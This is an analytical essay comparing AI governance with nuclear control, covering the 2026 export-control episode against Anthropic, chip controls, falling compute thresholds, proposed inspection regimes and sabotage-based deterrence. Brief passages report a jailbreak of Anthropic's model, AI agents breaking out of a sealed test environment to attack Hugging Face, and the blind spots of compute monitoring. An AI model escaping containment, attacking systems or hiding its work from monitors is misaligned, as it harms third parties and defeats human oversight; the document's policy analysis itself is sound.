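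The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. That works well for steel or ammunition, where the government wants more of what a factory already makes. It is much less clear that the Act can force a company to change its product or sell it on terms it doesn't offer anyone, though Hegseth assumed it could when he threatened Anthropic.

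A supply chain designation excludes a company from government work. Hegseth's wider ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic could have cut it off from the cloud companies that run its models. But the law doesn't go that far, as Stratechery noted, and Amazon could keep hosting Claude as long as it didn't use Claude in what it sold to the government. So a designation can cost a company a lot of money, but it gives the government no say over what the company builds.

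Dwarkesh Podcast adds some less formal ways the government could put pressure on an AI company. Data centres need power stations, which need federal permits. The government also enforces competition law, and it is a big customer of the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. An administration could quietly make its contracts with those companies conditional on their dropping Anthropic.

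The government could also become a part-owner. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) cites reports that senior Trump administration officials had also held early talks by June 2026 with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a cut of profits. The government already took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

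A small stake would give the public some of the profits but little control. Half the shares could let the government choose the directors, depending on the shares' voting rights. Either way, the government would make money when the company grew, which would give it a reason to regulate the company gently. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

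### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic, the closest it had come to directly commanding a frontier model. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

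On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

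The government eased the controls on 26 June by letting some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days during which the models were unavailable worldwide.

The apparent reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method exposed some software vulnerabilities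 and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Every other model the company tried, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same code. Anthropic still trained a new filter that it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time, although the filter also blocks more harmless requests.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

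The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence before it exports something. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Rozenshtein writes that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

He thought the legal basis plausible, at least on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but Fable's users see only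 its answers, not its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival might collect enough answers to train a copy. Its own rules, though, do not treat giving such a foreigner a finished program as releasing the source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

A customer sued on 23 June over these questions. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

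The government has lifted the old controls but still threatens new ones. Commerce reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included cooperating with the government on the security of future models, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks for this reason.

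The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). In an October interview in The Information, the Pentagon's Emil Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive powers on companies that do not cooperate (*Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). The result is something like a licensing system, but without the published standards and right of appeal that reactor operators have had since 1954.

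### Is the government a better holder?

Dwarkesh Patel agrees that it is crazy to leave superintelligence to private companies, but he sees no reason to think the government would do better. "Nobody is qualified to steward the development of superintelligence," he says on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The third step of the argument needs a comparison between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and showing that Anthropic is a bad steward does not provide one.

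Patel thinks the government could well be the more dangerous holder of frontier AI, because it already has police, prisons and an army. Until now the government has lacked the staff to watch everyone, whatever the law allowed. He estimates that having AI watch all of the roughly 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. This assumes that a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. He expects the annual cost to fall tenfold every year.

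He also answers the argument from chain of command by saying that an army of perfectly obedient AI systems would remove the protection people provide when they disobey. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov broke protocol by not reporting a warning of American missiles as an attack, because he judged it a false alarm. In 1989 East German border guards refused to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall. Michael seems to want obedient systems. According to SBS News, he said he would not allow Anthropic's models in his department while they had moral principles built in. But a system that can refuse bad orders can also refuse good ones, which is what worries the military.

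Events in 2026 partly support Patel. A federal court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, although an appeals court disagreed about the motive in the parallel case. The June order barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from using the model they might have needed to repair, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that any president could withdraw a model on a whim, because no law sets out when the government may do so or requires it to publish its reasons. But Anthropic won its case over the first designation, partly because the government's own records undermined its explanation, so Cato goes too far in saying that the lack of such a law leaves companies no way to go to court.

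But the government did get a flaw fixed within three weeks, and it has specialists who test frontier models. Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a fair process set out in law. The June episode is therefore better evidence against giving officials wide discretion than against giving the government a role at all.

Supporters of state control reply that somebody has to have the final say. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, and Thompson both think elected leaders should regulate the military, rather than corporate executives. Unlike a president, Amodei can't be voted out. Patel answers that an elected leader still has no right to persecute opponents, and that a company has no obligation to help.

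Both points are right, and they favour different arrangements. Luckey's point is a good reason for Congress, rather than a company, to make the rules for military AI. It is a weaker reason to let one administration own the technology, because an administration that controlled the best surveillance and persuasion tools would be harder to vote out. Ackerman's proposal has the same problem. If the public had owned the AI companies when Ackerman wrote in October 2026, Donald Trump's administration would have controlled them.

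Thierer opposes government control of AI on economic grounds, whether through outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, or through equity stakes and profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. He argues that companies discover what works by competing, and that if the government part-owned AI, officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches survived. He thinks broad taxes and general regulations could deal with the risks with less harm to innovation and free speech.

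This is a good answer to Sanders, whose proposal is largely about sharing wealth, but a poor one to Smith. If AI could overpower the state, slower innovation would do little harm by comparison and might even be welcome. Still, controlling AI would be much more disruptive than controlling the bomb was. Nobody outside the government needed nuclear weapons to run a business, but Anthropic had to apologise to its customers when it switched off Fable in June.

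## Where does the nuclear comparison break down?

Nuclear control depends on controlling fissile material, and model weights are nothing like it. Advanced chips are more similar, so much of the argument for governing AI like nuclear weapons depends on how well controlling chips can substitute for controlling fissile material.

### Anyone with a model can copy it

Plutonium leaves a country's stock when it is given away, stolen or used in a bomb, so an inspector can look for losses by comparing the stock with the records. The same check would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because they are a file and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. The weights of V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

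Inspectors can track bomb material, but people can copy an AI model, send it anywhere and adapt it. This is one of the main objections to the nuclear comparison in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises in Romanian.

The US government has tried to control copyable technology before. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

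That history suggests that laws to keep model weights secret could fail, but the comparison is imperfect. An encryption program short enough to print on a T-shirt will run on any computer, while a frontier model needs a server full of expensive chips to run and many thousands of them to train.

### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that governments can control computing hardware in a way they can't control data or algorithms, because hardware is physical and few firms make it.

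The supply chain for leading AI chips is admittedly a tighter bottleneck than uranium enrichment, which more than a dozen countries have learned to do. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to make nearly all the leading AI chips, most of them designed by Nvidia in California. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Other firms assemble the chips into servers and sell them to data centres, often through resellers.

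Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than nuclear material. Releasing a model's trained weights also has no nuclear equivalent, since it gives the result of the training to people who never had the chips to do it.

Another difference, at least as important, is that reactor fuel is not bomb material, whereas the same chip can train one model to read X-rays and another to design viruses in the same month. An inspector who finds 10 kg of separated plutonium learns that its owner may be able to build a bomb, but finding 10,000 chips shows only that the owner has a data centre, not what it is used for.

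### How well the chip controls have held

It is hard to imagine a government letting a rival buy plutonium in return for a share of the revenue, but the United States has agreed to do this with AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a slightly weaker version, the H800, to comply, and a year later Commerce barred that too. Nvidia then made the even weaker H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in August agreed to allow them for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% cut, and in January 2026 Commerce began to consider them case by case.

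Smugglers have also got round the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that the US Justice Department had broken up by December 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, it smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. One network that got caught is a poor guide to the total.

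The United States still has far more computing power than China. According to figures Gomes cites from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. The export controls are not the only reason for this gap, because American companies have also spent much more.

Gomes's main evidence that the export controls don't work is DeepSeek's R1, a model released in January 2025 that, according to the company, rivalled the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. But DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. So R1 is better evidence of a badly drawn rule and of DeepSeek's efficiency than of what strict controls would achieve.

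On this record, chip controls can limit how much AI a rival trains and runs, but they have not stopped that rival from building models nearly as good.

### The moving threshold

The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium can stay in use for decades because physics limits how little plutonium a weapon needs. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the US government has since said that 4 kg is enough. The requirement therefore fell by about a third over half a century or more of design work.

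The equivalent figure for AI falls much faster. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). As researchers find better methods and better data, they need less of it to reach the same level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

Compute needed = compute needed today ÷ *g*^*t*

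Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the same capability will take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7×10^24 FLOP, three years from now. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, it will take 10^26 ÷ 216, or about 4.6×10^23 FLOP.

The 5,000 smuggled chips are an example of how this affects hardware controls. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a training run typically gets about 40% of that, so 5,000 of them would do around 2×10^18 a second.

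| Yearly gain | Compute needed in three years | Time on 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 19 months |
| Twofold | 1.25×10^25 FLOP | 10 weeks |
| Threefold | 3.7×10^24 FLOP | 3 weeks |
| Sixfold | 4.6×10^23 FLOP | under 3 days |

A haul of chips too small to matter much today could be plenty in three years, even if nobody smuggles another one.

Nobody knows the yearly gain precisely. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months means a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Amodei guessed fourfold in January 2025, and some newer estimates are around sixfold. DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it using about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, compared with Epoch's estimate of about 2×10^25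 for GPT-4. That is a sixfold reduction, or nearly threefold a year, which is close to the middle of Epoch's range. A small group might gain less, since some of the gains seem to come from methods that help only in very large training runs.

Chips also get cheaper, with hardware costs falling by about 30% a year according to Stanford's AI Index, which Gomes quotes. If efficiency also triples each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.3 million in three years. Cost has kept some countries from building nuclear weapons. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval Politika carries in Russian translation, Sweden and Switzerland dropped their bomb programmes because they were too expensive. A country or gang that finds AI too expensive now can wait for the price to fall.

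A law that sets a fixed compute threshold has the same problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, one that needs 10^26 FLOP today would drop below that threshold in about two years. At sixfold a year, it would take 15 months. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each time they would catch more companies doing harmless work.

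The best defence of chip controls is that efficiency gains also advance the frontier. A country with ten times the chips gets the same gains and can use them to build a better model. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, chip controls can keep working, because any given capability matters less as the frontier advances. But a model that can help somebody make a virus remains dangerous even when better models exist elsewhere, unless those models have helped to build a defence. The fall in the computing power needed for a given capability therefore does much less harm to a policy aimed at China's army than to one aimed at terrorists.

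### A head start of four months

Most people who want a powerful model will download one rather than train it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, up from its estimate of about three months in October 2025.

These averages come from comparing the release dates of open and closed models with similar benchmark scores. Developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks, so an open model may be further behind in practice than its scores suggest. The gap for a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking or virology, may also be longer or shorter than the gap for general ability.

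Patel claims more than the data support when he says on Dwarkesh Podcast that within 12 months "everyone and their mother" will be able to train models as good as today's best. If the compute required falls threefold, a run of 10^26 FLOP would still take 3.3×10^25 a year later, which is more than six months' work for those 5,000 chips. A great many people will be able to use such a model within a year, but that is because someone else will have trained it and given it away.

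A non-proliferation policy that delays the spread of a capability by four months is still useful, because defenders can use the time to find and fix the vulnerabilities that a new model would expose. Giving Mythos first to a small group of partners was meant to allow this. A large software company might finish its repairs in four months, but many hospitals and power companies won't, and four months is very little time to develop a vaccine. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that if non-proliferation can provide only a few months' delay, the urgent job is to make society better able to withstand attacks.

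But open-weight models near the frontier exist because a few companies with thousands of chips pay to train them and choose to publish them. If those companies stopped, open-weight models would fall further behind. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a government would then need to restrict open-weight models and public access to capable closed ones, and to license new releases. They add that the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years, while an AI regime would constantly weaken, and one breakthrough that made training cheap could end it.

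They are probably right about the direction, but the burden depends on what the rule covers. A ban on publishing the weights of models that test above some level of danger would affect a handful of developers, while restricting ordinary access to the best models would affect everyone. The harder problem is that several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and no American law can stop them from publishing.

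Gomes makes a different objection, that restricting open models drives people to suppliers nobody can monitor. Some of his evidence is weak. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, but office workers' behaviour is very little guide to that of people who want to make a weapon. His stronger point is that people can already run smaller open models on ordinary computers, where no provider can monitor them, and nobody can recall those copies.

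### Several suppliers, for now

Patel objects to the nuclear comparison because AI can do a wide range of things and because no company has a monopoly on it. He agrees that if only one private firm could build nuclear weapons, the government would not let it veto their use. But he argues that the Pentagon could sign a voluntary contract with any of Anthropic's "half a dozen competitors", so it can't claim it has to seize Anthropic's property to get what it needs.

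The lead in frontier AI changes often. Artificial Analysis, which combines benchmark results into a single index, ranked xAI's Grok 4 first in July 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 first in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro first in November. In June 2026, the government used export controls on a model from a fourth company, Anthropic. Rankings like these cover ordinary tasks and include only models that outsiders can test, so they would miss a much stronger model that a company kept to itself.

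The number of leading AI companies depends on what a customer needs. Patel mentions the complaint that there are only three, but later in the same essay he counts half a dozen competitors to Anthropic. A department that wants documents summarised has at least half a dozen suppliers, while one that wants the best available hacking model may have two or three, and they could all refuse. Even then, the government would soon have an alternative. Patel points out that by 2028 it could probably run an open-weight model good enough to monitor camera feeds. That weakens the case for a takeover, but it also means that no company's refusal can prevent mass surveillance.

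Patel concedes that if one company got so far ahead that it might take over the world, "it would not be acceptable to have that entity be a private company." His disagreement with Thompson therefore rests partly on his forecast that many companies will compete "at each layer of the supply chain".

The AI supply chain is already uncompetitive at the bottom, since ASML has no competitor for its best machines and TSMC has few for its best chips. Chips are a plausible counterpart of fissile material because they are scarce, but that scarcity is also a reason to doubt that AI will stay competitive, since whoever controls the chips can decide who gets to compete. Yet governments have left ASML in private hands and use export licences to control whom it sells to. The parallel with frontier AI is loose, because a machine tool can't overthrow a government, but ASML shows that a private monopoly over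 something vital need not end in state ownership.

The forecast could fail for the leading companies if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI. A four-month lead is modest while progress is slow, but it could put one company out of reach if progress sped up sharply. Anyone who accepts Patel's concession therefore needs a way to tell when it applies. A government would have to decide in advance how big a lead is too big, and it would need access to models that companies have not released.

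If several companies have a capability, the state doesn't need to seize a particular one to get it. But this doesn't address Noah Smith's worry about private armies. To him, six companies with superintelligence would be six warlords. Nobody would be happy for companies to own nuclear bombs just because they compete with each other.

### Ordering a strike and releasing a model

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), a political scientist who studies non-proliferation, compares the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike with the power of Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, she thinks the comparison is useful here because it shows the danger of leaving so much to one person. This worries people in the nuclear case too, and members of Congress have proposed bills to stop a president from using nuclear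 weapons first on his own authority. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

This part of the comparison therefore supports bringing more people into the decision, not a state takeover, which could replace one person's decision with another's. This is easier with AI because a president who thinks missiles are on their way has minutes to decide, while a company tests a new model for weeks, giving a regulator time to review the results and object.

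Gibbons argues that control over nuclear weapons and control over AI are subject to different checks. Voters choose a president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors. She is right that executives have no democratic mandate. But impeachment cannot stop a launch order, and in June a single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide. The company had less protection from the government than Gibbons implies.

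A nuclear launch order directs particular weapons at particular targets, whereas releasing an AI model gives millions of people a general tool, and any harm comes later, from what some of them do with it. Gibbons quotes the Foreign Affairs article's claim that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. A government that owned the developers would still face this problem once it let the public use the models.

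Gibbons's second theme is what the Pentagon calls surety, which means keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". She says that models deserve the same treatment if AI is as dangerous as some experts claim, but she doubts this is possible. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives one reason, which is that companies make money by making their models widely available. Gibbons also cites an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly sealed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

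Secrecy and guards reduce a nuclear weapon's value relatively little, because its main purpose is to deter enemies, which it can do from a silo. Similar controls would destroy most of an AI model's value, because a model is useful only when people use it.

Some surety is still possible, depending on how a company releases the model. Before release, the developer can keep the weights on guarded servers and limit who uses them. After release, a company that runs the model itself can watch for misuse, repair a fault or turn the model off. No one has that control over a missile in flight, and the company loses it once it publishes the weights. Gibbons's remedies, which include stricter test environments and delaying the release of more capable models, all apply before the weights are published.

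### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons responds with the example of Albert Einstein, who signed a letter in August 1939 warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany could be building them. Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. Germany never came close to a bomb, and the Americans continued work on their own after Germany surrendered.

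China is a more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons, since anyone can download Chinese models and test them. But the AI race has a less clear finishing line. AI Frontiers points out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually. The Manhattan Project could finish, but a government that ran a crash programme and built the best model in the world would, at the current pace, have to do it again within months.

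AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima. According to Minval Politika's translation, the Foreign Affairs article argues that incidents in which models got out of test environments have alarmed Washington but are too remote from ordinary life to sustain political pressure for lasting oversight. That may be so, but a catastrophe doesn't guarantee agreement either, since the Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima. The US government has also acted without a disaster, when it moved against Fable in June after a report of a jailbreak.

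Congress passed a domestic law on atomic energy in 1946, 22 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This order fits the advice of two nuclear policy specialists in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

The historian Adam Tooze distrusts the comparison for another reason. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people choose such precedents for their comforting endings, and in this one the arms race was managed and the West won the Cold War. The history in the Foreign Affairs article makes that ending look much less comforting. Israel stopped the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes with air strikes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and the United States sent fighters armed with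 nuclear weapons to protect a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. The two governments were one or two decisions away from nuclear war when both tightly controlled their weapons and no private company owned any.

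## Would nuclear-style inspection and deterrence work between states?

A government that takes over its own AI companies still has to worry about other governments. During the Cold War, states dealt with this partly by allowing inspections and partly by threatening each other. Researchers have proposed AI versions of both.

### What an "IAEA for AI" would check

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that countries follow them, and share the benefits of the technology, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. A second agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would allow only countries whose regulation the agency had certified to import the best AI chips.

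The agency would concentrate on how developers make a model, because the finished model is only a file. Belfield's plan and a 2025 proposal for a "Compute Pause Button", by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, together suggest a check along these lines:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it and where it is. Sellers verify their customers, as banks do, and auditors make random visits to see that the chips are where they should be.
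2. A developer planning a training run above a set size, such as 10^26 FLOP, tells its government in advance and submits a risk assessment.
3. During the run, the data centre reports how much it is using its chips. An auditor can also send a cryptographic puzzle to chips picked at random. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with a run that nobody declared. The auditor doesn't see what the chip is computing.
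4. Inspectors visit the data centre, look for chips that somebody has tampered with, and compare what they find with the usage reports.
5. Independent testers examine the model before release.

Random checks can work surprisingly well. Imagine a country with a million registered H100s, where a developer secretly trains a model with 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. At about 4×10^14 useful calculations a second per chip, this takes some 32,000 chips, or 3.2% of the total. Suppose inspectors can tell whether any chip they pick is part of a secret run. If a share *f* of the chips is involved and they check *n* of them, then:

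Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Inspectors who checked only 100 chips would detect the run 96% of the time. If the developer spread the run over a year, it would need about 7,900 chips and the same check would detect it 55% of the time, but inspectors would also have time to check again.

The odds of detection get worse as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after three years training the same model would take about 1,200 chips for 90 days. A sample of 100 chips would include one of them about one time in nine, and inspectors would have to check around 2,500 chips for a 95% chance of finding one.

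### What inspectors cannot yet verify

That calculation assumes two things that inspectors can't count on. One is that every chip is in the registry. Random checks of registered chips can't find a hidden data centre, just as visits to Iraq's declared nuclear sites didn't find its undeclared ones. Satellites and electricity records might reveal a large hidden site, since 32,000 H100s use roughly 45 megawatts with cooling. But plenty of ordinary data centres use that much, so inspectors couldn't tell from power use alone which sites held unregistered chips.

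The other assumption is that inspectors can tell what a chip is doing. The cryptographic puzzle shows only that a chip is busy, and it may be busy answering customers' questions. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt millions of problems and rewarding the good attempts. On the chip, generating these attempts looks much like answering customers, so training and ordinary use are becoming harder to tell apart.

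Al Ramiah and colleagues would build some of the rules into the hardware. A chip could stop after a set number of calculations, need a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. One co-author belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, which gives the team reason to be optimistic about a pause, but they concede that not all of these mechanisms are ready, especially those that need changes to the hardware. Chips that companies have already bought don't have these mechanisms.

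In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied more than 50 years of nuclear monitoring to assess how hard it would be to verify compliance with an AI treaty. Baker looked mainly at rules for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and concluded that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. To do so, they would need to develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete inspection system in advance, whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will. This is encouraging for large training runs, but has little bearing on a small group that modifies a model it has downloaded.

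Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it could expose companies' proprietary information. The treaty has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret biological weapons programme that defectors later exposed. AI companies have even more to lose from inspections, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the whole product.

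Inspection would also matter most in the United States and China, which lead in frontier AI. The IAEA is a poor precedent for this, because it inspects the big nuclear powers only lightly. Access to chips, the reward for cooperating, matters little to the United States, which controls much of the supply, and will matter less to China as it learns to make its own.

The START treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match, because the two strongest powers inspected each other. Under START I, each side could station inspectors around the clock at certain sites to search any vehicle big enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty. The later New START treaty relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. It also showed how easily a dispute about something else can end inspections. Russia halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later,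 citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but without visits each found it harder to be sure that the other was doing so.

### Objections to the IAEA model

Critics of an IAEA for AI say that governments agreed on the nuclear danger when they founded the agency in 1957, but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield answers that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will produce evidence about the other dangers. Two years later, this answer looks half right, because governments have more evidence but still disagree. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that fears about AI were a "hoax", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Just before the assembly, the leaders of more than 20 countries,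 most of them European, had called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the call.

A second criticism is that inspectors can't count software as they count uranium. Belfield replies that this is true of a trained model but not of training, which needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's and draw five gigawatts, which is as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce and too much to hide. But he admits that his plans would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. His reply therefore holds best for the largest runs.

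Belfield thinks most assessments show that the IAEA has been remarkably successful at building agreement on standards and catching violations, though some critics say it has failed. It caught North Korea and Iran, but it has to leave enforcement to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. If a similar agency for AI caught either country cheating, it could tell the world, but the other country would have to decide how to respond.

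### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from that last possibility. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence before it was finished, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and everyone might suffer if it lost control of the system. Knowing this, each government would hold back from a bid for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

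The sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly interfere with training, perhaps through hackers or an insider. If that didn't work, it could openly use cyber weapons against a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The authors want governments to make these stages clear to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

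AI deterrence resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an attack, and satellites and radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas AI deterrence is meant to prevent a state from finishing a research project. A rival can count the data centres from above, but it needs spies to learn what matters, which is how capable the models inside have become and how soon they will improve.

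The trigger is also much less clear than a nuclear strike, which is hard to mistake once it lands. *Superintelligence Strategy* pays most attention to "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and so speed up their own improvement, but this would probably come gradually. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that companies increasingly use AI to help build the next generation of models, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A rival would have to decide at what point between today's practice and full automation things had gone too far, and two rivals might well choose different points.

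The biggest difference is in what survives a strike. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could destroy all of the other's weapons. Missiles on submarines would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate, so attacking first gained nothing. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the threat works only if the AI project is easy to destroy. Every government would therefore want to bury, scatter or hide its data centres, and each precaution would weaken deterrence. The superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable when they limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but they could see each other's defences and both could still retaliate. In a study that Hatz reviews, Baum and colleagues suggest that states could live together fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. That would discourage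 the attacks on which mutual assured AI malfunction depends.

A strike may not achieve much. It could destroy the chips, but the developer may have copies of the weights elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how they made the model. Attacks on nuclear programmes have had similar limits. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq later worked on enrichment in secret. Such attacks can buy time, sometimes a lot of it, but they can also lead a government to hide its work better. The United States and China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran could not.

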